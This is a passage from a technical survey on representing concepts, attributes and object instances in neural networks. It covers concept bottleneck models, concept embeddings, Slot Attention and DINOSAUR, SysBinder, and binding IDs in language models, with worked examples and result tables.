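| Raven | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blackbird | 2 | −2 | −1 |

For a photograph of a distant raven, the first stage predicts 0.9 for black plumage, 0.8 for black beak and 0.2 for large. The scores are

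- crow: 0.9 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 2.3
- raven: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1
- blackbird: 1.8 − 1.6 − 0.2 = 0

The model answers "crow", with a probability of 52% after the usual conversion of scores to probabilities. A birdwatcher who can see that the bird is large changes the value for size from 0.2 to 1. The scores become 1.5 for crow, 3.7 for raven and −0.8 for blackbird, so the answer becomes "raven", with a probability of 89%. If the birdwatcher had instead changed the value for the beak from 0.8 to 1, crow would still have had the highest score, by 2.7 to 2.3.

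Correcting an attribute changes a number in the model, not the object being classified. The attribute also need not cause the outcome that the model predicts. For example, swelling may help a model grade arthritis even if it does not cause arthritis.

Koh and colleagues simulated a user who always knows the true attributes. On the X-rays, correcting two attributes reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected only visible attributes and grouped related ones, so that one answer about wing colour set all the wing colours. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, chosen in random order. These results are optimistic because real users would make mistakes.

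How the model was trained affects how well corrections work. When Koh and colleagues corrected all ten knee attributes, the independent model did best, although it had been slightly worse without corrections. Its second stage had been trained on true attributes, which are what a user supplies. Full correction slightly increased the jointly trained model's error on the X-rays when λ was only 0.01.

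Suppose, for example, that joint training leads the first stage to give small birds 0.1 for "large" and big birds 0.3. The second stage can compensate with a weight of 10, so that a big bird adds 3 to the score. If a user then enters 1, that value adds 10, far outside the range produced in training. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) tests several correction methods on both independent and joint models and reports broadly similar findings for the two.

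Many recent versions don't need attribute labels for each image. They use a model like CLIP to compare the image with attribute names, which often come from a language model. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, identified a flaw in several of these designs. If one table of weights, A, turns an image's vector h into attributes, and another, B, turns the attributes into an answer, then

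$$B(Ah) = (BA)h$$

The two tables act as a single table, so with enough attributes the model can work as an ordinary linear probe, whatever the attributes are called. Models whose attributes were random strings or terms from Roman law exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. When Tapli and colleagues added a ReLU step to the attribute predictor, the choice of attributes did affect accuracy. So an attribute's name in a diagram is no evidence that the model depends on that attribute.

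### What one number leaves out

A bottleneck loses accuracy if the listed attributes don't determine the answer. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original attribute labels for each bird photograph, without the images. The best classifier identified the species correctly only 37.5% of the time. Those labels come from one person per photograph and contain errors, so this figure is not a strict limit on accuracy, but it is far below the 70% or more that bottleneck models commonly reach. The remaining accuracy must come from visual details that the labels don't record, which may or may not relate to the named attributes.

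Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built artificial tasks to isolate the problem. In one, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two attributes is present. The numbers for the two attributes determine the answer, but a linear second stage can't compute it from them, just as a linear probe couldn't read the square's colour when the colour depended on whether two numbers were equal.

In another task, Dot, even an unlimited second stage would fail if it received only true yes-or-no attributes. Each input encodes two arrows, and the attributes record which side of a fixed line each arrow points to. The answer is whether the arrows' dot product is positive, meaning that they point in broadly the same direction. The arrows (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 4, while (2, −1) and (−1, 2) have a dot product of −4. All four arrows lie on the same side of the line, so both pairs have the same attributes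 but different answers.

In a test on photographs of faces, eight yes-or-no attributes defined 256 classes, but the model was deliberately given labels for only six of these attributes, so each combination of the six leaves four possible classes. If the missing attributes were evenly split and unrelated to the others, perfect knowledge of the six would identify the right class only a quarter of the time.

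One remedy is to add unnamed numbers to the bottleneck. This improves accuracy, but the second stage can then rely on the unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting the named attributes in such a model had little effect on its answers.

### A vector for each attribute

The concept embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gives every attribute a vector instead of one number. For each attribute i, the network computes two vectors from the image, one for the attribute's presence and one for its absence. It uses both to estimate the probability p that the attribute is present, then mixes them:

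$$\hat{c}_i = p_i \, c_i^{+} + (1 - p_i) \, c_i^{-}$$

Suppose the vectors for "white wings" are (1, 2) for presence and (−1, 0) for absence, and the network estimates the probability of presence, p, at 0.1. The mixture is 0.1 × (1, 2) + 0.9 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.2). If a user reports that the wings are white, p becomes 1 and the vector becomes (1, 2). The network computes both vectors separately for each image, so the vectors for two birds with white wings can differ and retain more detail.

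The second stage receives all the mixed vectors, and the two stages train jointly. Each of the 112 bird attributes has a vector of 16 numbers, so the second stage receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. To prepare the model for corrections, training replaces each estimated probability with the true value a quarter of the time.

The vectors recovered much of the lost accuracy. On Dot, models with vector-sized bottlenecks outperformed those with one number per attribute by up to 45 percentage points. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik later compared the designs on more datasets in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (2026). On a handwritten-digit task, the ordinary bottleneck reached 23% accuracy, the concept embedding model 92% and a network without attributes 94%. On the birds, the figures were 65%, 76% and 80%.

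Corrections remained effective, and the model tolerated a few wrong ones better than ordinary bottlenecks did. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the vector for the wrong state contains information useful for the answer. But this means a vector labelled "white wings" describes more than the wings. They found that this attribute's vectors were close together for birds of the same species. Saralajew and colleagues confirmed that the vectors carry species information missing from the probabilities a user sees, which is a form of leakage. Some of the extra accuracy therefore comes from information that the attributes' names don't describe.

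### Dividing attributes into finer ones

Concept Splitting, a method by Hill and colleagues, finds more specific attributes by looking for differences among the vectors for a single attribute. For example, pictures labelled only as "contains vegetables" may have different vectors for that attribute depending on whether they show onions or carrots.

1. Train a concept embedding model on the broad attributes.
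2. Collect its vectors for one attribute, and separate the pictures in which it predicts the attribute from the others.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each set of vectors.
4. Treat each item in the autoencoder's dictionary as a possible finer attribute, and label a picture with it if the item is active.

A hierarchical concept embedding model, or HiCEM, then trains on both the broad and the finer labels. It builds the vector for the presence of vegetables by adding the vectors for onions, carrots and so on, each multiplied by its probability. Some finer attributes occur only when the broad one is absent. The model estimates the probability of the broad attribute as the average of the highest probability among the finer attributes that imply its presence and one minus the highest probability among those that imply its absence. If onions have a probability of 0.8, carrots 0.3 and the most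 likely attribute implying absence 0.1, the estimate is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85.

This formula assumes that the finer attributes cover every case. A picture of leeks could receive a low score for vegetables if the autoencoder had found only onions and carrots. If a user corrects the model by marking carrots as present, the model sets the other finer attributes of vegetables to zero, even if the picture also shows onions.

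Hill and colleagues tested the method by withholding known finer attributes from training and matching them to the attributes it discovered. They scored each match by how often a picture with the attribute ranked above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison model had the same design but received no labels for finer attributes.

| Dataset | Finer attributes, with splitting | Finer attributes, without splitting | Task accuracy, concept embedding model | Task accuracy, HiCEM |
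|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.93 | 0.86 | 92% | 92% |
| Artificial shapes | 0.93 | 0.88 | 89% | 87% |
| Birds | 0.85 | 0.81 | 76% | 74% |
| Animals | 0.88 | 0.73 | 98% | 98% |
| Artificial kitchens | 0.88 | 0.75 | 66% | 65% |

Using the finer attributes lowered accuracy by at most two points. Their scores are inflated, however, because Hill and colleagues discarded any discovered attribute that did not match a known one with a score above 0.7. Correcting the finer attributes often improved the answers, though some corrections had no effect or made the answers slightly worse.

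ImageNet has no list of finer attributes to compare against, so Hill and colleagues named the discovered attributes automatically and asked 20 people about them. When asked whether a discovered attribute was an example of the broad one, participants answered "yes" 60.6% of the time and "they are the same" another 7.3%. They answered "yes" 3.8% of the time for random words, so the method finds more than chance would. Participants judged that a picture showed the named attribute in 54.8% of cases and that it did not in 38.7%. Either the grouping or the automatic name could have caused these apparent errors.

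In *Digging Deeper* (2026), Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik added another level, so that "apple" could divide into attributes such as "red apple". They replaced the sparse autoencoder with a hierarchical one modelled on Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE. On new artificial kitchens, the first discovered level scored 0.80 and the second 0.79, and task accuracy was within about a point of the shallower model's. Only the artificial kitchens had labels for the deepest level, so it is unclear how well that level works on photographs.

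### Merging attributes that occur together

*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) merges overlapping attributes instead of trying to separate them. It starts with CLIP's similarity scores between an image and each attribute name. These scores overlap heavily, and a photograph of only a cat's face can score high for "tail". A network learns to combine attributes such as "tail", "muzzle" and "hair" into eight nodes and predicts the answer from them.

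Each node computes a Choquet integral, which is a weighted average that also includes pairs of attributes:

$$C(u) = \sum_j a_j u_j + \sum_{j<l} \big( b_{jl} \min(u_j, u_l) + c_{jl} \max(u_j, u_l) \big)$$

Here u lists the attribute scores, and the weights a, b and c are never negative and add up to 1. The minimum of two scores is high only if both scores are high, and the maximum is high if either is. Suppose "ear" scores 0.8 and "muzzle" scores 0.6, and the weights are 0.5 on ear alone, 0.2 on the minimum and 0.3 on the maximum. The node's value is then 0.4 + 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.76. An attribute's share of the node is its own weight plus half the weight of each minimum or maximum that includes it, which gives 0.75 for ear and 0.25 for muzzle.

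On pictures of cats, dogs and cars, one node combined ear, muzzle and torso, while another combined bodywork, number plate and engine. The network formed these groups without being given them. Early in training, one attribute tends to gain most of a node's weight, and related attributes gain weight later. The result comes close to Chang's idea of collecting features under the concept they belong to, but the groups depend on which attributes occur together and help with the task.

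With eight nodes for every method, CHOQOLATE had the best accuracy on two of four datasets. On one of these, which involves recognising types of places, it scored 64.2%, against 56.9% for the next best method. Eight nodes were too few for 200 bird species. Accuracy there was 34.2% in the main comparison and 54.6% in another experiment on the same number of species, so it is unclear how much using only eight nodes reduced accuracy.

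A user can also use the shares to remove an attribute from the whole model instead of correcting it in one picture. In a dataset where water birds usually appear against water, Kazmierczak and colleagues deleted the background attributes after training. Accuracy on the worst-affected combination of bird and background rose from 46.5% to 68.3%, though with large variation between runs. However, an attribute can only raise a node's value, so the model can't count the absence of ears as direct evidence for a car.

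### Attributes without owners

Like a feature code, a list of attributes for a whole image doesn't record what each attribute belongs to. Even when the name includes a part, as in "red wings", the network may predict the attribute from another part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each attribute score came from a single small patch of the image, and checked whether that patch lay near the right part of the bird. With labels assigned by species, the patch was near the right part for 80% of the head attributes but only 18% of the body attributes. The model often inferred the attributes of bodies, wings and tails from the head, since the head identifies the species and the species determines every label. With labels assigned to each photograph, the figures for heads and bodies were closer, at 59% and 46%, but those for tails and legs were only 8% and 4%.

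A hierarchy can link some attributes to the concepts they describe. For example, placing "red apple" under "apple" ties red to apples. But the model then needs another attribute for red peppers, and the tree doesn't record that the two share a colour. The list of attributes also doesn't show which of two apples in a bowl is bruised.

A model that finds the right parts can still mix up the attributes of two birds in the same picture. The patch-based model takes each attribute's highest score anywhere in the picture, so swapping the birds' beaks would not change the scores. Likewise, a user who sees that the model has misread one bird's wings can change "red wings" only for the whole picture, even if the other bird's wings are red.

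## Instances: separate representations for separate objects

Two identical white cups stand on a table. Both fall under the concept "cup" and have the attribute "white", but they are separate instances. If someone pours tea into the left cup, the right one stays empty. A list of attributes for the whole scene doesn't record which cup is full.

Listing combinations of properties instead of single properties still doesn't distinguish two identical objects from one. The object code of Huang and colleagues has one entry for each kind of object, so a picture of two empty white cups has the same code as a picture of one. A representation of instances needs a separate vector, or slot, for each cup. In a single photograph, identical cups differ only in position, so a network can represent "the cup on the left". But if someone swaps the cups before a second photograph is taken, the network can't detect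 the swap from the photographs.

### Slots that compete for patches

The standard way to get slots is Slot Attention (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020, *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*), a layer that can be added on top of any image encoder. It turns N patch vectors, x, into K slots, s. The slots start as random draws from one learned distribution, so no slot is reserved for cups or the left side of the picture. The layer then repeats three steps, usually three times.

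In the first step, the slots compete for patches. The layer takes the dot product of every patch with every slot, after passing both through learned linear maps k and q, and converts the results into shares:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \exp\big(k(x_i) \cdot q(s_l)/\sqrt{D}\big)}$$

Here a is the share of patch i that goes to slot j, and D is the number of entries in each mapped vector. The shares of each patch add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can take a larger share only if the others take less. Ordinary attention instead makes each slot's weights add up to 1 across the patches, so two slots could take the same patch in full.

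In the second step, each slot takes a weighted mean of the patches, using its shares as weights and a third learned map, v:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}}$$

In the third step, a small network combines each slot's old value with its mean, u, to produce the new value. All slots use the same network.

Repetition helps because a small random difference between the slots grows until each has almost exactly one cup. For example, a picture might have just two patches, (2, 0) from the left cup and (0, 2) from the right, and two slots that start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). This example leaves out the learned maps and the scaling by √D, and each slot simply becomes its weighted mean. The left patch has dot products of 1.2 and 0.8 with the slots, which gives the first slot a share of 0.60. By symmetry, the first slot's share of the right patch is 0.40, so its new value is 0.6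 × (2, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 2) = (1.2, 0.8). In the next three rounds, its share of the left patch rises to 0.69, 0.82 and 0.93.

If both slots had started at the same value, each would have taken half of both patches, and they would have stayed identical. The random start prevents this at first, but *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) points out that slots can also become similar after an update, and the layer then has trouble separating them again.

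The patch vectors must differ too, so Locatello and colleagues add position information to them. Without it, two identical cups in identical surroundings would produce identical vectors. Each slot would then get the same share of one cup as of the other, and repetition could not separate them.

The grouping into objects comes from training, since nothing in these steps defines an object. During training, a decoder has to rebuild the picture from the slots. It turns each slot separately into a small picture and a mask that marks where that picture should appear, then combines the results. The loss is the squared difference from the original image, and training uses no object labels or outlines.

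This works very well on simple pictures. Locatello and colleagues tested it on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, using those with up to six objects. The masks scored 98.8, where 100 is a perfect match with the true objects and 0 is the score expected from random grouping. A version that replaced Slot Attention with an ordinary network, which always outputs its slots in a fixed order, scored 60.4. Removing the colours barely changed the result. The layer also worked on scenes of up to ten objects, without further training, when the researchers raised the number of slots from seven to eleven.

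The score ignores the background, which Slot Attention tends to spread across all the slots. On a dataset of coloured blocks, one of the five training runs divided the pictures into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the average. They expected the method to have more trouble with complicated textures and backgrounds.

### From simple shapes to photographs

Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, found that on photographs the original method fell back on patterns that ignored the objects. They blamed the training target, which was the image's pixels. A decoder can quickly reduce its pixel error by getting the colours roughly right, and colour separates the objects in CLEVR but not a spotted dog from a patterned carpet.

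Their model, DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention and changes what the decoder rebuilds. The target is the set of patch vectors, h, from a frozen, self-supervised encoder, usually DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. If z stands for the slots, the loss is

$$\| \text{Decoder}(z) - h \|^2$$

Patch vectors from such encoders vary less within an object than pixels do, so one slot can describe many patches of a spotted dog with little loss of accuracy.

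The simpler of their two decoders copies a slot to every patch position, adds a code for the position, and predicts two things there: a patch vector ŷ and a score for how strongly the slot claims the position. A softmax turns the scores of the K slots into weights m that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\, \hat{y}_k$$

The weights also serve as the slot's mask.

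The improvement seems to come from the change of target. When Seitzer and colleagues gave Slot Attention frozen DINO features as input but trained it to reconstruct pixels, it divided images into stripes. When they trained the encoder from scratch and used DINO features only as the target, the results were about as good as with a pretrained encoder. Targets from four self-supervised methods all worked. One was the masked autoencoder, which had the weakest same-object signal in the tests by Li and colleagues, so a good target may not need a strong same-object signal.

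*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) uses slots to control a robot arm. Its encoder cuts the camera image into 196 patches, which Slot Attention sorts into seven slots. In one example, 122 patches went to a slot for the table, and slots with fewer patches held the cube, the arm and the marker for the cube's destination.

Whether a slot holds an instance needs a separate check. Seitzer and colleagues compared the masks with regions outlined by people, matching each outlined region to the mask that overlapped it best. The overlap is the shared area as a percentage of the combined area. They did this twice, first with a separate region for every object and then with a single region for each class, such as all the people together. The table includes their second decoder, a transformer that predicts the patch vectors one after another from all the slots at once.

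| Decoder | PASCAL, single objects | PASCAL, whole classes | COCO, single objects | COCO, whole classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each slot separately | 39.5 | 40.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| All slots together | 44.0 | 51.2 | 31.6 | 39.7 |

PASCAL is another standard collection of photographs, less crowded than COCO's. Both decoders match classes better than single objects, and the gap is much larger for the transformer. The transformer often puts related objects in one slot, so two cups might share a slot that represents "cups" in general. It reconstructed the features with about half the error of the simpler decoder, but the simpler decoder separated instances better. Low reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether slots represent instances, as it was to whether sparse autoencoders had found the right features.

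The absolute figures are also low, partly because the masks have only 14 × 14 cells. DINOSAUR was still a large advance, and *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) describes it as gradually becoming a new paradigm in the field. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared its slots with ungrouped patch vectors on new combinations of properties and found that slots did better in the harder settings.

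### Slots with a block for each attribute

Slots separate objects from one another, but each slot still mixes its object's attributes together, and nothing marks which of its numbers represent colour. *Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) introduces SysBinder, a model that divides each slot into blocks and encourages each block to represent one kind of attribute, such as colour, shape or position.

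SysBinder begins like Slot Attention, in which slots compete for patches and each slot takes a weighted mean of the patch features. It then splits each slot's mean into M equal segments and uses each segment to update only the corresponding block of the slot. Each block has its own small network for this update, so a slot's colour block never directly receives the segment meant for shape.

After each update, the block passes through a bottleneck. Block m has a memory C of learned prototype vectors, shared by all the slots, and the model replaces the block's value with a mixture of them:

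$$s_{n,m} \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s_{n,m}\, C_m^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) C_m$$

Here n is the slot and d is the length of a block. Suppose d is 2 and the memory holds two prototypes, (2, 0) for red and (0, 2) for blue. The scaled dot products of a block (3, 1) with these prototypes are 4.24 and 1.41, which become weights of 0.94 and 0.06. The block's new value is (1.89, 0.11), close to the red prototype. Because every slot uses the same memory, red takes roughly the same form in a red cube as in a red sphere.

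The blocks specialise through training on reconstruction alone, without labels for what each one should represent. Researchers work out what a block represents afterwards, by grouping similar values of that block and looking at the objects in each group. In simple scenes, Singh and colleagues found one block that sorted objects by shape, another by colour and a third by position. In scenes with elaborate surfaces, one group contained spheres with very different textures. Without the prototype memory, the model separated objects just as well, but its blocks were much less specialised.

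The most direct test is to swap blocks between objects. Singh and colleagues swapped the colour blocks of two objects in a scene and decoded the result. The new picture showed the objects with their colours exchanged and their other properties unchanged, even when this produced combinations the model had not seen. However, they used only computer-drawn scenes and say that performance is still far from perfect.

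Stammer, Wüst and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Concept Binder*, turned the blocks into symbols. They trained SysBinder on unlabelled pictures and sorted each block's values into clusters. For each cluster, the system stores a few representative values, which can be averages (what psychologists call prototypes) or actual examples (exemplars). A block from a new object gets the symbol of the nearest stored value. An object that took up 2,048 numbers becomes a list of at most 16 symbols, such as B4, D4, H1.

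The short code loses little information about an object's attributes. A classifier trained on 2,000 labelled objects from CLEVR predicted attributes with 97.3% accuracy from the symbols and 98.9% from the original blocks. With only 20 labelled objects, it was more accurate from the symbols (88.6%) than from the blocks (79.1%).

Stammer and colleagues also built Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. Yellow spheres might stand for 1, and the system has to learn this mapping from a few examples of each digit. One misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. With ten examples per digit, a standard solver completed about half the puzzles using the symbols, compared with about 61% using slots trained on labelled attributes and none using SysBinder's own discrete codes.

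People can inspect a symbol by looking at its examples, and can merge two symbols that both mean purple or delete one that means nothing. They will often need to. In one test, a classifier had to recognise large grey cubes. The symbols it relied on included four for grey, each in a different block, and one of these also covered red. None of the symbols stood for cubes, so the classifier had in effect learned to recognise any large grey object.

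These models come closest to Chang's plan of attaching each feature to a concept, an instance or an attribute. A slot is an instance, a block is a type of attribute, and a symbol (a "concept" in Stammer and colleagues' terms) is an attribute value such as purple. The models have no level for general kinds. "Cube" is another value in the shape block, and nothing connects it to the attributes that all cubes share. Treating a recurring combination of symbols as a concept, as formal concept analysis does with attributes, could add that level, but neither model does this.

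### A bottleneck that describes each object

For photographs, a simpler option is to take the objects from an existing detector. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) adds such a detector to a concept bottleneck model. The resulting model, OCB, works in four stages.

1. A pretrained detector draws boxes around possible objects. OCB discards boxes that are very small, very large or uncertain, and boxes that mostly overlap a more certain one. It keeps at most k of the rest.
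2. OCB cuts out each box and enlarges it.
3. SpLiCE, a method based on CLIP, describes the whole image and each cut-out as a short weighted list of words from a large vocabulary.
4. OCB combines these lists, and a linear layer predicts the answer from the result.

Its developers also created a test, COCOLogic, from COCO photographs. Each photograph belongs to exactly one of ten classes defined by logical rules. "Leash vs Licence" requires a dog or a car but not both, "Empty Seat" requires a couch or chair and no person, and "Pair of Pets" requires exactly two of cat, dog and bird.

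| Model | Accuracy on COCOLogic |
|---|---|
| Words for the whole image only | 58.8% |
| The same, with as many active words as OCB | 60.0% |
| OCB with a general-purpose detector (SAM) | 62.4% |
| OCB with a detector trained on COCO (Mask R-CNN) | 68.8% |

The second row controls for length, since OCB's lists contain more words and a longer description might help by itself. Length accounts for only 1.2 of the 10 points between the first row and the last. But the best detector had learned to find the categories that the rules mention. With SAM, which can outline things of any kind, the gain over the equally long description was 2.4 points. That is probably the fairer estimate for a task that has no detector trained on its categories.

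COCOLogic also tests instance representations less than its name suggests. A perfect list of the object categories in a photograph would be enough to apply all ten rules, without counting objects or matching attributes to them. "Pair of Pets", for example, counts categories rather than animals, so two dogs and a cat qualify but two dogs alone do not. OCB probably does better because small objects are easier to recognise when cut out and enlarged. Five of the classes contain about 98% of the 24,493 photographs, and "Pair of Pets" has only 56, so overall accuracy barely reflects performance on the rarer rules.

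The fourth stage involves a trade-off between a compact description and knowing which object each word came from. Suppose the cut-outs of the two cups produce these lists:

- left cup: white 0.6, chipped 0.5
- right cup: white 0.6

Adding the lists gives 1.2 for white and 0.5 for chipped. The summed list stays the same length however many objects there are, but it doesn't show which cup is chipped. Joining the lists end to end keeps that information, but makes the input longer with every box. The linear layer must then learn separate weights for "white" in the first box and "white" in the second, although the order of the boxes depends only on the detector's confidence scores.

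On COCOLogic, adding reached 68.8% with three boxes and 65.4% with ten, while joining reached 66.3% and 60.2%. Taking the highest value of each word, which discards even the number of objects, did about as well as adding, at 68.7% with three boxes. This would be expected, since the rules only concern whether objects are present. Joining might do better than both on a test with questions such as "is the chipped cup full?", because neither the sum nor the maximum contains the answer.

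### Alice, Bob and their tags

Language models have the same problem with text. If a passage says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a model that retained only the names Alice, Bob, France and Thailand could not tell whether Bob lives in Paris or Bangkok.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark the pairs with tags, which they call binding IDs. A language model computes a vector for every word or piece of a word at each layer. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the vector for a person e in pair k, and the vector for a country a in the same pair, are sums:

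$$\Gamma_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The f terms represent who or what is mentioned. The b terms are tags that depend only on the pair. "Alice" and "France" carry the tags for pair 0, and "Bob" and "Thailand" carry the tags for pair 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's.

They tested this by changing the tags while leaving the names alone. They estimated the difference between the two country tags by averaging over 500 sample passages. They then added this difference to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand, which should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, still answered according to the original text.

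| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both restores the original pairs, so the last row matches the account's prediction. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. These results are stronger than those for image encoders, where probes found information about objects but did not show whether the network used it.

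The tags seem fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in passages with three pairs with others. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same kind of passage and 71% with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 33% for guessing. Larger models showed the pattern more clearly. However, one question-answering task appeared to use a different mechanism that ties the two items together directly.

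Such tags help only while each word keeps its own vector. If a model summed the vectors, the total would be the same however the people and countries were paired, as with the plain sum for the red square and blue circle.

#### Order, names and pointers

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) later investigated what the tags consist of. They studied passages in which the coffee is in Box Z, the stone in Box M, the map in Box H, and so on for seven boxes. In the middle layers of several models, they found a direction along which the boxes' vectors line up in order of mention. When they moved the vector for Box Z one step along this direction, Llama 2's answer for the contents of Box Z became the stone. After two steps, it became the map.

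The tags for successive pairs would then be more like positions on a rough scale than like arbitrary labels. In one example from Dai and colleagues, the second and third steps both led to the map, because each place in the order covers a range of values.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) added two alternatives to this positional account. When the question is about Box M, the model might find the answer through the second pair (positional), through the pair that contains "M" (lexical), or through a pointer already formed to the word "stone" (reflexive). In an ordinary passage, all three give the same answer, so an experiment on such passages can't show which one a model relied on. They can give different answers if a researcher copies the model's internal state into its processing of a different passage. Suppose the new passage puts a pen in Box M, then a key in Box Q, then the stone in Box T. The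 positional mechanism would lead to the key, the lexical one to the pen and the reflexive one to the stone.

Four studies from 2026 add further qualifications.

Language models process text from left to right, so the vector for "Alice" can't contain a country that appears later in the sentence. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that this vector can still act as an address the model uses to look up the country. If a probe fails to read "France" from the vector for "Alice", that isn't evidence that the vector is irrelevant to the answer.

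One word can also belong to two relations. If Alice prepares the food and Bob eats it, "food" needs a link to each of them. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that open-source models have difficulty representing two such links on one word, but the most advanced models can do it. It is unknown how they do this. They might combine the links in one vector, or they might store one of them on a neighbouring word.

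According to *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), when two boxes in a story swap contents, a model updates the tag of the box in question and uses the new tag to retrieve the contents, rather than rebuilding its representation of every box. A researcher looking for a complete, up-to-date list of boxes and contents inside the model might therefore not find one.

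Models that combine images and text seem to use a spatial version of the tags. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that these models bind features through indices that depend on where an object is rather than what it is, and traced binding errors to failures of these indices. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) locates the main source of the ordering signal in the image encoder, with a second source in the language model. Amplifying the signal corrected some of the models' mistakes on natural images. A location index would distinguish the two identical cups, which differ only in where they are.

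### What counts as one object

Slots, boxes and tags all require an input that can be divided into objects. A passage about Alice and Bob names them, but a photograph doesn't include a list of the objects in it.

What counts as one object can depend on the task. A waiter can treat a cup and saucer as one object to carry, but someone loading a dishwasher has to handle them separately. DINOSAUR isn't given a task that would determine how to group things, and Seitzer and colleagues found that the number of slots determines whether it divides objects into parts. They add that any fixed number of slots is often wrong.

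A model can have separate levels for wholes and parts, with a link from each part to its whole, as in Chang's scheme. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (2026) tested slots of this kind. The links did not improve the match with true objects over ordinary DINOSAUR, nor did they ensure that the slots covered the parts people had marked. Increasing ordinary DINOSAUR's slots from 7 to 35 raised its overlap with whole objects from 18.2 to 23.1 on the images with marked parts, but made its masks worse in the study's main tests. The right number of slots therefore seems to depend on the images as well as the task.

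DINOSAUR used seven slots for COCO photographs, which often contain dozens of objects. If thirty people stand in front of a building, most slots that represent people must represent several, and such a slot is closer to the concept "person" than to any instance of it. In pictures with fewer objects than slots, several slots can represent the same object. *When Slots Compete* (2026) addresses this by merging slots, and *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) discards any slot that receives almost no attention. These corrections adjust the number of slots to the picture, but they still need a rule for deciding when two slots represent the same object.

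Clouds may have no correct count, since two can drift together without any moment at which they become one. Grass and sky don't come in countable units either. Semantic segmentation allows for this by giving grass a class label without numbering instances. Slot methods have no such category, so they must put the sky in one large slot, as with the robot's table, or spread it over all of them. OCB gained least on SUN397, where such scenes are common and classes include "sky" and "desert sand". Describing individual objects raised accuracy there only from 74.8% to 75.3%.

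Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, can leave an object visible only in separate pieces. A dog standing behind a tree trunk appears as a head on one side and a tail on the other. Slot Attention can assign both regions to one slot because its weighted mean doesn't require the patches to be next to each other. For the same reason, it can also assign two separate dogs to one slot. Position information helps to separate two dogs, but it also makes the halves of a single dog harder to group. The same-object signal that Singal measured in patch vectors also faded with distance, so widely separated halves would be hard to match.

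When a tree trunk hides the middle of a dog, the reconstruction loss covers only the visible parts, so a slot that represents just the head and tail can score as well as one that represents the whole dog. Training on video could encourage a model to represent the hidden part, because doing so before the dog walks out helps it predict the next frame.

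## Does organising features by concept make a network easier to interpret?

Slots, blocks and bottlenecks all give parts of a network a stated role, partly in the hope that people will then understand how it reaches its answers. Most of the evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which predict named attributes and then predict the answer from them. The case for interpretability has four premises:

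1. Every unit has a name that people understand.
2. The unit encodes what its name describes and nothing else.
3. The answer depends on the units in a way that a person can follow.
4. People who see the units judge or act better.

The fourth premise needs its own evidence, because a model that meets the first three may still not help people, and people may find a model helpful even if its units contain more than their names suggest.

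### Names that people understand

When a bottleneck learns from expert labels, each unit is named after the label it predicts, so the first premise is almost guaranteed to hold. It is less certain when a language model writes the list of attributes. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), such lists can include attributes that are irrelevant or not visible in a picture, and can run to ten thousand entries.

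Expert names can also confuse non-experts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested bottlenecks on members of the public in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They changed "buff breast" to "warm-colored chest", and used only six attributes because earlier work suggested that people find long lists impractical. People may understand a name but still disagree about when it applies. Most can see whether a sparrow has a striped chest, but "operational tone", one of the attributes for emails, is more a matter of opinion. The first premise is easy to meet with a short list of visible qualities, but longer or vaguer lists need checking with the people who will use them.

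### One attribute, two species

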